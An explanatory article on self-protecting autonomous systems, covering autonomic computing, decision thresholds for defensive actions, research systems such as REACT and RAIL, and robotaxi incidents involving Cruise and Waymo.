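# Self-protecting autonomous systems: when a machine should act on its own to defend itself

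## What is a self-protecting system, and what can its defence cost?

A self-protecting system is a machine or program that detects threats to itself or its surroundings while it runs, and responds without waiting for a person. The threat may be an attacker, a broken part or a fault that has spread from somewhere else. The response, or defensive action, can range from writing a line in a log to shutting down a refinery. Cars, buildings and industrial plants all contain such systems, and in each a defence can hurt someone even when it works as designed.

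The term "self-protecting system" comes from computing. In March 2001 IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Software was becoming too complex for people to run by hand, so administrators would set the goals and the systems would manage themselves. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described four parts of this self-management: a system would configure, optimise, heal and protect itself.

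They gave self-protection two senses. A system defends itself as a whole against malicious attacks and against cascading failures that local repairs have not fixed. It also uses early sensor reports to anticipate and prevent problems. Later writers call these reactive and proactive defence. A cascading failure spreads from part to part and can start without an attack. In *Safeguarding Critical Infrastructures*, Gamez, Nadjm-Tehrani and colleagues cite a fault on a Swiss transmission line that caused a widespread blackout in Italy.

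Security researchers have since tended to narrow the idea to attacks. For physical machines the wider sense is more useful, because a car's front sensor that goes dark may have been hacked or hit by a stone, and the car's software has to respond before anyone knows which. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO on protecting ships and aircraft, likewise recommends correcting abnormal behaviour quickly, whether or not anyone has classed it as malicious.

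### One suspicious command, step by step

Kephart and Chess divided each system into a managed element, which does the work, and a manager, which watches and controls it. The manager repeats four stages (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), using a shared store of knowledge in each. Engineers call this loop MAPE, or MAPE-K when they include the knowledge. Finner and colleagues still build on this design, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) applies it to a quadcopter drone.

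A hypothetical controller operates the cooling-water valve on a chemical reactor. At three in the morning, it receives a command to close the valve, sent with a valid password.

In the monitoring stage, the manager records the command, the workstation that sent it, the reactor's temperature and the valve's position. In the analysis stage, it compares these with a stored model of normal operation. Nobody usually closes this valve while the reactor is hot, and this workstation has never sent such a command at night. The command is suspicious but could be legitimate, because an engineer may have sent it after finding the pipe spraying water onto an electrical cabinet.

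Better software does not remove this uncertainty. Chess, Palmer and White, in *Security in an autonomic computing environment* (2003), accept that even the best detection methods will miss some attacks, raise some false alarms (detections of threats that are not there), or both. Yuan, Malek and colleagues, in *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems* (2013), note that designers find it hard to detect more attacks without also flagging more harmless events.

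The manager then plans its response. It could refuse the command, hold it until a second person confirms it, cut the workstation off the network or start shutting the reactor down. It may choose by following a rule or by comparing the expected cost of each option. Kephart and Chess already expected elements to refuse services that didn't fit their goals and to require extra validation for dangerous or implausible instructions. Recent designs keep a similar check even when the planner is far more inventive. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026), agents built on language models propose defences for networks of connected devices from a catalogue of only ten countermeasures, and the system executes only combinations that have passed validation.

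Execution sends the orders to the valve or the network switch. Then the loop starts again with readings that the response has changed. For example, a manager that has cut off the workstation no longer receives any data the workstation supplied.

The stored policies are a weak point. Kephart and Chess warned that an attacker who alters them gains far more leverage than they would over an ordinary system. Chess and colleagues give the example of a planted policy to send out confidential data, which the system would use every available resource to carry out. A cruder attack, which leaves the policies unchanged, is to imitate an intrusion. If the imitation is good enough, the controller may shut down the reactor in defence, causing the disruption the attacker wanted.

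### Who decides, and when

*A Taxonomy and Survey of Self-Protecting Software Systems* (Yuan and Malek, 2012) sorts the research along nine dimensions. Several mostly concern programmers, but the question of who makes the decision concerns everyone. In the paper's running example, an intruder gets into an online bank. The system may alert an administrator, who disables access, or follow a written rule that disables any account that retrieves more than 100 kilobytes of data. Several servers may also run side by side and vote on which of them is infected.

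Yuan and Malek found that few of the systems they surveyed left the decision to an algorithm alone. They say this is because wrong decisions are damaging and nobody has a good way to measure how secure a complex system is. Most systems relied on rules, which are still human decisions, but made in advance by someone who could not see the situation.

The main reason to let a system defend itself without waiting for people is speed. Attacks often run at machine speed, and Finner and colleagues estimate that a security team would face hundreds of decisions during one incident. They therefore pair a fast local loop, which follows rules, with a slow loop in which people at a central desk consider the whole situation.

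Some evidence suggests that automation can be accurate as well as fast. Chess and colleagues describe an antivirus "immune system" from the 1990s that captured suspect files, analysed them and distributed cures. Its recognition patterns produced fewer false alarms than those picked by human experts, although experts had doubted that this was possible. However, these were IBM researchers describing IBM's own work, and the system still passed difficult viruses to a human. It also dealt with files, where a mistaken quarantine wastes an afternoon of someone's time.

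The drawbacks of a defence also depend on when it acts. Most systems in Yuan and Malek's survey reacted to threats, but some systems act on a schedule, for instance by replacing a running server with a fresh copy every fifteen minutes in case an intruder has gone undetected. In a data centre, this requires some extra hardware. Industrial plants are harder to interrupt. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook for computers that control physical equipment, says that operators must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component, a routine fix in an office, is usually unacceptable.

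Two of the design patterns in the taxonomy make defence less disruptive. Containment puts a protective layer around a resource, such as a proxy that inspects every request before it reaches the resource. Redundancy keeps spare copies running. With a spare, the bank can cut off an infected server and its customers may notice nothing. Without one, Yuan and Malek observe, cutting off the machine keeps the data confidential and intact but availability suffers. The bank's customers then cannot log in, and in the reactor's case the cooling may stop.

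### A ladder of defensive actions

Defensive actions differ in how much they take away, and from whom. This table lists them roughly in order, from mildest to most severe.

| Defensive action | Example | How reversible | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Log a command, save camera footage | Operation continues unchanged, but copies of personal data are hard to recall | The people in the recordings |
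| Alert | Sound an alarm, call a guard | Easy to cancel, unless people have already reacted | People who rush out, or who ignore a true alarm after many false ones |
| Restrict | Block an account, require a second approval | Quick, if someone with authority is within reach | Legitimate users, most of all in an emergency |
| Isolate | Cut a network link, seal off a zone | Usually possible after inspection and repair | Whoever relies on the isolated part or is inside it |
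| Degrade | Reduce speed, switch off functions | Usually possible once checks succeed | People who needed the lost function |
| Stop | Halt a car, shut down a plant | A restart may be slow, and some consequences are permanent | Passengers, workers, customers further along |
| Act on outsiders | Push past a person, release gas, strike back at a computer | Often irreversible | Attackers, bystanders and people the system mistakes for attackers |

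An alert is the last level of defence at which the machine leaves the physical response to a person. NIST describes a door that signals that someone has forced it, after which security staff go and look. At later levels, the system itself takes something away.

How well an action can be undone depends heavily on what the system protects. Chess and colleagues propose that an attacked system cut its links, shut down the affected machines and restore them from a secure backup. That comes close to full reversal for software with a clean copy in storage, but an injured passenger can't be restored from a backup.

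The order of the rungs also depends on the machine. The drone in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* can switch from its mission to flying back to its starting point, which is degradation. A quadcopter that stops its motors in the air falls on whatever is below, so stopping can hurt bystanders as badly as the actions in the table's last row. For a car at a kerb, stopping harms nobody but is hardly a defence.

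Offensive action, the last rung, differs from the others because the person it harms may have no connection with the system. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) includes offensive as well as defensive measures among security technologies, so engineers at least count it as an option.

Finner and colleagues make proportional response one of their six design principles. They also want the owner to set the thresholds at which the system acts, to reflect how much risk the owner will accept. This is reasonable for milder actions, such as blocking an account or taking a server offline for an hour, because the owner bears much of the loss. It becomes less reasonable as the actions grow more drastic, because the owner is then accepting risk on behalf of other people, such as a passenger in a halted car or a family living beside the plant.

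### Where safety and security conflict

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate attack or misuse. The two usually support each other. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that a system open to security breaches is also open to the safety failures that result. For example, the drone could steer into an obstacle if its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, gave it false data.

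The two professions reason differently, though. According to Control Design's *Safety vs. security* (2024), safety analysts weigh how severe and how likely a harm is, while security analysts assume that a breach will happen. The difference makes sense because two parts of a machine seldom fail at the same moment by chance, but an attacker can make them do so.

An ethical constraint limits what the system may do to people, even when crossing that limit would make the system safer or more secure. A designer may never trade away a hard constraint. Soft constraints are preferences that a designer may weigh against other things, and they may differ from person to person.

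Suppose a driverless car on a motorway detects false steering commands arriving over its radio link. For security, the car should cut the link and stop at once. But a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, and without the link the passenger may be unable to reach the company's staff. If the same car were in a side street with people trying to force its doors, driving off might protect the passenger. Whether the car may hit someone as it drives off falls under the ethical constraint, and can't be settled by improving its locks or brakes.

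In buildings, the conflict arises in the choice of door lock. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock opens and a fail-secure lock stays shut. *Fail safe vs fail secure*, a guide from the manufacturer Axis Communications, sums up the choice as people first or assets first. If a fire cuts the power, a fail-secure door keeps thieves out, but it also traps the occupants unless it has a mechanical release on the inside.

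A locked cockpit door has contributed to a disaster, although a person controlled it rather than an autonomous system. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001. In 2015, a co-pilot used the locked door to keep his captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, according to the French investigation's findings as reported in The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525*. The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit.

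In the plant's night-shift example, pressure is rising when the operator mistypes a password several times and the console locks. NIST's guide calls for strict access control that does not hamper the operator, and it states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Designers will not foresee every such clash, so Control's *The clash of safety and security* recommends that every organisation have a default rule ready in case one happens in the middle of the night.

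NIST's priority resolves the case of the locked console, but it helps less when every option impairs safety. This can happen when the defence is a shutdown, because a stop that protects one site can make another unsafe. The same guide describes how a disrupted communications network could force a large generating unit offline, unbalancing the grid and blacking out a wide area, including its water treatment works.

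The word "self" causes part of the difficulty, because a defence may protect the machine, the people who depend on it, or its surroundings, and these can require different actions. If the valve controller disconnects itself to keep out malicious software, it protects itself, but the workers need the cooling to continue and the neighbours need the chemicals to stay inside the vessel. NIST puts human safety first and the process after it, much as Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics put a robot's survival below human safety and human orders.

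Not every system has that ranking. Finner and colleagues write partly about warships, where the priority is to preserve the mission, and they would restart an infected component or give it a new task for the sake of the larger system. An engineer therefore decides what counts as the "self". If the engineer includes only the vehicle, a driverless car that has stopped undamaged and locked out its attackers has defended itself successfully, even if a frightened passenger inside cannot get away.

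## How does a machine work out whether to defend itself?

The simplest method is to compare the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from waiting. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In the earlier chemical reactor example, the controller has received a suspicious command to close the cooling valve. We assume for now that its only defence is to shut the plant down.

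Let p be the probability that the command is an attack, D the damage that a shutdown would avert if it is, and F the cost of a needless shutdown. If the controller waits, its expected loss is p × D. If it acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. (The other two cases add nothing. Ignoring a harmless command is free, and D is the damage averted after subtracting whatever a justified shutdown costs.) Acting is cheaper when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

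p > F / (F + D)

If a shutdown would avert $1,000,000 of damage from an attack and a needless one costs $50,000, the controller should shut down when the probability of an attack is above 50,000 / 1,050,000, or about 4.8%. It should therefore shut down even when there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong. The threshold is low because a missed attack costs twenty times as much as a needless shutdown, so stopping one attack justifies any number of needless shutdowns below twenty.

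D covers only the damage that the response prevents, so a slower defence requires more certainty. If half the harm is already done by the time the shutdown takes effect, D falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%.

Having a milder option changes the answer too. Suppose the controller can also hold the command until a second person confirms it, which costs $500 if the command was harmless and saves $400,000 if it was harmful. Holding is worthwhile once p passes about 0.1%. Shutting down is still better than doing nothing once p passes 4.8%, but it is better than holding only once p passes about 7.6%. A machine whose only response is drastic will therefore use it at a lower p than a machine that can try a milder one first.

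### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In the rule, p is the chance that there is an attack when the detector raises an alarm. The detector's accuracy is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is an attack, which can be very different, so it does not give p directly.

Suppose the controller checks the plant once a minute, and one observation in 100,000 belongs to an attack, or about one attack every ten weeks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless observations. Over ten weeks it will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. This is well below the 4.8% threshold, so the controller should not shut the plant down on the alarm alone. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, there are about ten false alarms for each true one, so an alarm is right about 9% of the time and the controller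 should act on it.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 observations | Chance that an alarm is right | Average result of shutting down at each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | Loss of about $49,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% | Loss of about $39,700 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% | Gain of about $44,600 |

Catching more attacks barely makes a detector's alarms more reliable. If a detector caught every attack but still had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, therefore argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. The problem has persisted through many generations of detectors. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented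 Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats Axelsson's point that even a 1% false-alarm rate means thousands of false alarms a day at realistic volumes of network traffic, which is too many for many detectors to be usable.

The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption. In practice it is often the least reliable number in the calculation, and nobody knows it for a new kind of attack. If attacks were ten times as common, the detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate would also be right 9% of the time when it raised an alarm. The same alarm could then justify a shutdown at a plant that criminals are targeting, but not at one that is rarely attacked.

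In the last row of the table, "acting pays" means that the plant comes out ahead on average, even though it shuts down needlessly about once a week, ten times for each real attack. The staff may well disconnect the detector long before the benefits make up for those shutdowns.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between responding to every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Waiting helps because it allows time for more evidence. If a second detector with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate also fires, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 91%. But the errors may not be independent, since two sensors on the same pipe can fail from the same leak, and an attacker who can fool one may be able to fool both. The longer the machine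 waits, the less damage a response can prevent.

### What speed costs in practice

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this trade-off in a simulation. A language model judged security alerts from a two-day run containing 73 attacks, and the paper compared three ways of acting on its verdicts. In the first, a human reviewed every alert. In the second, the system immediately isolated the suspect computer or account if the model called it malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a human. The third was a stricter automatic policy that required 95% confidence.

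Human review contained 32 of the attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but it contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model wrongly closed alerts about real ones. Of the 16 actions it took each day, 2 hit innocent targets, such as an engineer it cut off during an incident.

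Raising the threshold to 95% cut wrongful actions from 2 a day to 1.3, but it also cut correct ones from 14 to 12.7. The stricter policy lost nearly two correct actions for each wrongful one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful isolation does almost twice as much harm as delaying a correct one. Locking an engineer out of the controls of a hot reactor could easily be that harmful, but locking an office worker out of email probably isn't. The run was also dense with attacks, and the share of wrongful actions would probably be higher on a quieter network. The paper concludes that automation suits a narrow set of actions where confidence is high and a mistake does little damage.

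### REACT: choosing among 33 responses

A car has many more possible responses than "isolate" or "wait". *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of the same name that chooses among them inside the vehicle. Carmakers usually rely on remote security centres, where experts analyse reports from the whole fleet. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has warned that responding to a serious attack this way can take days or weeks. In the meantime, the car must either keep using a compromised part or do without it.

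The researchers collected 33 responses, including taking no action, and sorted most of them by what an attack does to the car. An attack may falsify information, disrupt timing, leak data, make a system unavailable or change how the car behaves. Sorting by result lets the car respond to an attack nobody has seen before, as long as the detector can identify what has gone wrong. If the car's behaviour has changed, for instance, REACT can restart the faulty system, switch to a backup source of data or enter a safe mode. Some responses suit any attack, such as isolating a component or notifying the security centre.

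REACT then scores the attack. It rates the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy at 0, 1, 10 or 100 points each, and also rates the car's surroundings. The attack's score is the weighted sum of these ratings. Security experts set the initial values. Each response gets a benefit score on the same four kinds of harm, and another score for how much it reduces the availability and performance of the car's systems.

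In the prototype, each weight was either one or zero, so all the factors that counted at all counted equally. A severe loss of privacy could add as many points as a severe threat to life. The older method that REACT adapts scored safety and finances on a scale ten times as high as the other two factors. The researchers put all four factors on the same scale so that they could adjust the balance through the weights, but the moral priorities in the formula then depend entirely on how those few weights are set.

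Hamad and colleagues compared three ways of picking a response. The first takes the response with the greatest benefit, provided its cost is lower than the attack's impact. The second takes the response with the lowest cost, under the same condition. The third combines cost and benefit in a single weighted score. The third was the fastest, but it couldn't enforce a limit on cost, so it sometimes chose a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact. They therefore ruled it out for a fully automatic system and preferred the first.

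After choosing a response, REACT checks that the car can carry it out. If the response is to switch to a backup camera and the car doesn't have one, for example, REACT tries its next choice. Once a response has run, the detector checks whether the attack has stopped. If the attack continues, REACT lowers the failed response's benefit score before choosing again. If it has stopped, REACT randomly shifts the weights by up to 20% so that attackers can't learn to predict what the car will do.

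The team tried the system on two attacks. In one, doctored images fooled the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h on a rural road and disturbed its control of acceleration. In the other, an attacker extracted information from the entertainment system of a stationary car, which could be a first step towards reaching more critical parts. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, even the slowest of the three methods took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response. A car at 70 km/h travels about 60 centimetres in that time.

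The speed is impressive, but the experiment tested only how the software chose its responses. The researchers made it reject each of its own proposals to see what it would suggest next. They did not carry out the responses on a car's control units, so the results don't show whether safe mode would have kept the car on the road. The random shifts also did not work as planned in the camera attack. Safe mode scored so far above the alternatives that a 20% change did not affect the choice, so an attacker could have predicted it.

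A more basic gap is that REACT assumes its detector is reliable and makes no allowance for false alarms. This amounts to setting p at 100% in the threshold rule, so a response only has to do less harm than the attack. Every problem in the table above has to be solved before REACT starts work.

REACT also treats speed oddly. Higher speed raises the attack's impact score, from 200 points when stationary to 300 at 100 km/h in the camera attack, but does not affect the cost of the response. A drastic response therefore becomes easier to justify as the car goes faster, although restarting the system that controls acceleration is surely more dangerous at 100 km/h than at a standstill. In the tests, REACT chose the same response at every speed because the other scores were already so high.

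### RAIL: acting by degrees

A car can brake a little instead of either carrying on or entering safe mode. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called RAIL that takes more control from the driving software as the danger grows.

RAIL watches three cues, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- the steering cue rises when the car's actual path curves differently from the planned one, as it would if someone injected false steering commands;
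- the collision cue rises as the time left before hitting something gets shorter;
- the lidar cue rises when the pattern of laser readings looks unlike normal readings, which may mean that someone is faking or blocking them.

It multiplies each cue r by a weight w, and the weights add up to one. It then combines them into a risk score:

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

Engineers call this formula a noisy-OR. Without the weights, a single cue at its maximum would push the score to 1, regardless of the others. If all three weights are equal, one cue at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33, two give 0.56, and all three give 0.70, the highest score possible. A single cue can therefore trigger a defence if the threshold is 0.30 but not if it is 0.35, even when the road and the attacker are the same.

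Wasif and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for steering, 0.4 for collision and 0.3 for lidar, and RAIL steps in when the score exceeds 0.3. A lidar cue at its maximum, with the other two at zero, therefore scores exactly 0.3 and triggers nothing. This did no harm in their lidar test, because the attacker faked an obstacle, which also set off the collision cue. An attack that hid a real obstacle would probably not set off the collision cue, but the researchers did not test that case.

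The score is also not a probability of attack, although it runs from 0 to 1 and its inventors describe it in terms of probability. A score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that someone is attacking the car, so an engineer can compare the score with F / (F + D) only after measuring how often attacks occur at each score.

When the score passes the threshold, RAIL picks a "shield", such as a brake bias, a speed cap or a guard on the steering. It blends the shield's command with that of the driving software:

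final command = (1 − α) × driving software's command + α × shield's command

Here α is the shield's share of control, from 0 to 1, and it grows with the risk. Suppose the driving software commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and the shield commands braking at 3. With α at 0.25, the two cancel out and the car holds its speed, while at 0.75 it brakes at 2. RAIL also smooths the score over time and limits how fast α can change, which prevents jerky driving but delays the full response to a sudden threat.

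Blending works well for braking, where a command halfway between the software's and the shield's is usually sensible. Blending steering commands is harder, because if the software steers left around an obstacle and the shield steers right, averaging the two sends the machine straight into it.

A human can take over at any time, and RAIL learns from these takeovers. It scores a shield as successful if no takeover follows within a set period, then subtracts a small penalty for interfering. Without that penalty, the system overused its shields, average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and the car completed fewer trips.

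The researchers tested RAIL in a driving simulator against several other learning methods. In the command-injection attack, false signals changed the steering or acceleration by up to half its full range, for five seconds in every thirty. In the lidar attack, a phantom object appeared four metres ahead on the same schedule. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, an earlier method in which a human expert coaches the driving software.

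| Simulated attack | Measure | RAIL | HAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Trips completed safely | 68% | 62% |
| Command injection | Trips in which a human took over | 37% | 74% |
| Command injection | Trips ending in a crash or off the road | 34% | 65% |
| False lidar readings | Trips completed safely | 80% | 77% |
| False lidar readings | Trips in which a human took over | 3% | 17% |
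| False lidar readings | Trips ending in a crash or off the road | 11% | 20% |

RAIL clearly did better, especially in how rarely it needed rescuing, but it still crashed or left the road in a third of trips under command injection. Even without an attack, it completed 85% of trips, compared with 100% for a human expert, and only 41% in a second simulator. Tests with real vehicle hardware were still to come. On this evidence, gradual response looks like a sound idea, but RAIL is far from reliable enough to carry a passenger.

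### Working out the best moment to act

REACT and RAIL both depend on thresholds and weights that someone chose or tuned. Other research tries to calculate the best threshold from a model of the system. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, treats defence as a problem of timing, in which the defender at each moment either continues as normal or uses up one of a limited number of defensive actions.

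In the thesis's first case, the defender runs a computer network and can't see whether an intruder is inside, only counts of serious alerts, minor alerts and login attempts. After each reading it updates its belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything it knows so far. It earns a reward for every step in which customers have service and takes a loss for every step in which an intruder is inside.

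This extends the simple rule in two ways. The defender accumulates evidence, so a series of mildly odd readings can justify a response that no single alarm would. It also considers that acting now uses up an action it might need later.

Hammar proves that the best strategy still has a simple form: act once the belief passes a threshold. If the defender has several actions, each has its own threshold, and the thresholds never fall as the actions are used up. The defender should take its first action, perhaps revoking users' login certificates, at a belief no higher than it needs for its last, cutting the network off from the outside world. Engineers have long escalated in roughly this way by instinct, and Hammar's proof gives a mathematical reason for it.

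The proof holds only if the loss from an intrusion exceeds the value of the service. That is a natural assumption for a company's website, but it may be false where the service is cooling water for a reactor. With more than one action, higher alert counts must also be stronger evidence of an attack. This first case also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed script, while later chapters deal with attackers who adapt.

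Earlier researchers had mostly tested such strategies in simulation. Hammar built a working virtual copy of a network, with 31 servers in the first case, and ran attacks on it. He used the measurements to build a mathematical model, then tried the resulting strategy on the copy. If the strategy performed badly, he could revise the model and repeat the process. This is a much better test than simulation alone, although the copy has no real customers. The strategy is also optimal only for the model, so if the model gives too little weight to what customers lose in an outage, the strategy will cut them off too readily.

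Hammar acknowledges that small, deliberate changes to the inputs can mislead strategies of this kind. This gives an attacker another way to provoke a needless defence. Although his thesis is devoted to full automation, he also accepts that some responses cannot be fully automated, because some incidents are too complex or ambiguous, or raise ethical questions. Better algorithms would not remove those ethical questions. He leaves the question of how to involve human operators to future work.

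### Whose damage, and whose cost?

The threshold rule assumes that the same party bears both D and F, which is often untrue. Suppose a needless shutdown costs the plant's owner $50,000 and costs the hospitals and factories that depend on its output another $450,000. Counting only its own losses, the owner would shut down once the chance that an alarm is right reaches 4.8%. Counting everyone's losses, the threshold should be 33%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time would therefore lead the owner to shut down, and people who had no say in the decision would bear most of the cost.

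An owner can also set the threshold too high. If the owner would bear only $100,000 of the $1,000,000 in damage from an attack, because the chemicals would drift over other people's houses, its threshold rises from 4.8% to 33% and it will wait too long to act. Such an owner has good reason to avoid spurious trips, the automatic shutdowns that happen when nothing is wrong, but too little reason to protect the neighbours.

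Published formulas tend to weigh costs and benefits from the operator's point of view. *Joint Security-vs-QoS Game Theoretical Optimization for Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (Bozorgchenani, Zarakovitis and colleagues, 2023) multiplies an attack's severity by its probability to get its risk, then divides the reduction in risk by the time, energy and money the response takes. The money term includes human suffering from the loss of a service, but only as an economic value equated with the attacked firm's losses. That may be tolerable for a telephone network, but in a car or a chemical plant the harm often falls on someone other than the firm.

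Adding up everyone's losses would correct some of this, and is probably the least an owner should do. It would still require a price for a trapped passenger or a dead neighbour. Governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide how much to spend on road safety, so pricing risk to life is not absurd in itself. It is harder to defend when a machine chooses to endanger a particular person, without their consent, to protect someone else's property.

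Treating such a harm as infinitely bad does not help either. If F is infinite, the threshold becomes 100% and the machine never acts. If D is infinite, the threshold becomes zero and the machine acts on any sensor signal, however faint. If both are infinite, because someone may die whether or not the machine acts, the formula is undefined.

Another option is to rule out some actions before the calculation begins, as a hard ethical constraint, and apply the threshold only to the rest. Hammar's framework can forbid particular actions in particular states, and Hamad and colleagues rejected their weighted-score method because it could not enforce a limit, though their limit was only that a response should do less harm than the attack. A rule that the car may never lock its doors on a passenger who is trying to get out could go in the same place in the program, but someone would have to decide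 to include it.

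## What should a self-driving car do when it or its passengers are under attack?

A driverless taxi's main defence is to stop. This works for most faults, because a stationary car can't run anyone over, but it works much less well in an attack, because the attacker often wants the car to stay where it is. On a railway crossing, stopping can be fatal. The best-documented cases come from two American companies. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, no longer runs robotaxis.

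When an automated car cannot or should not continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The risk is minimal only relative to the car's other options at that moment, so it can still be high. Waymo says in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public utilities regulator, that it designs its software to reach this state whenever a car meets conditions outside its operating limits, such as widespread snow or ice on the road. An angry man on a dry, well-mapped street may not count as such a condition. The software may treat him as a pedestrian in the way and wait for him to move.

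The table sets out the main options for a car in trouble.

| Response | Where it helps | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Sudden loss of steering or sensors on a slow street | On a motorway or railway, in the path of a fire engine, or with attackers outside |
| Pull over | A fault that leaves the car steerable, with a clear kerb nearby | When someone may be under or beside the car |
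| Continue at reduced capability | Getting off a bridge, out of a tunnel or away from a threat | When the lost function is the one that detects pedestrians |
| Accept remote guidance | A slow, confusing situation, such as a blocked street | When the link fails, an attacker controls it, or too many cars need help at once |

Even a simple stop takes some judgement. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped between a railway crossing's barrier and the track. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026), Waymo said the lights had just begun to flash and braking hard enough to stop before the barrier risked a collision from behind. The car was more than 2.5 metres from the rails, and the train passed safely. Waymo said its cars had handled over 300 similar crossings without trouble, but it stopped using routes with such crossings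 while it ran more tests.

Continuing at reduced capability is similar to what RAIL does when it gradually blends in braking. A car with one failed camera could keep driving slowly until it is off a bridge. But if that camera covers the kerb side, the car needs it most when approaching the kerb.

Remote guidance is weaker than many riders probably assume. The press report *Self-driving Waymo stops in the middle of traffic in viral video* describes a Waymo that had stopped on tram tracks with a trolley waiting behind it. A support agent told the riders that staff could "provide suggestions to the car" while it continued to drive itself. This arrangement is sensible because it keeps staff from steering a car through traffic over a delayed or broken video link, but it also means that the agent may have little direct power over the vehicle.

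### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A human-driven car hit a woman on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by the automated vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman, reconstructs the events using the investigation that Cruise commissioned and published. The dragging happened when a safety feature made the car pull over to try to reach a minimal risk condition.

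*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes several errors that led to the dragging. The software did not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after the impact. It then misclassified the robotaxi's own collision with her as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by clearing the lane. By the time the robotaxi started to pull over, the software was no longer taking into account that the vehicle had probably just run over a person. One camera had a partial view of her legs, but the software did not detect that the robotaxi was dragging her.

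Pulling over after a light knock to the side is a sensible rule, but here the software applied it after misdiagnosing what had happened. Nothing in the sequence allowed for a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in REACT does either.

Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving again. Waiting would have blocked a lane, perhaps for a few minutes. The remote assistance contractors could have answered the car, since they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's own crisis team had to work it out early the next morning.

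Cruise did not volunteer this part to regulators. Its investigators blamed the omission on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards the government. The company lost its permit to operate in San Francisco and took its cars off the road, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

An attacker is often touching the car or standing within arm's reach of it, and if he slips, the software may not detect where he has fallen. This risk makes Waymo's reluctance to move its cars near people easier to understand.

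### Is stopping a safe default?

Staying put can also cause problems, even if it looks safer given how much harm moving can do. In December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's cars stopped in lanes and junctions with their hazard lights on, and riders could not reach support by phone, according to Jalopnik's *San Francisco Power Outage Stopped Waymos Dead In Intersections*. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the junction outside his flat and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to collect him. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

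While human drivers mostly make different mistakes at different moments, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can all stop for the same reason and need help from the same staff at once. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculated that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance.

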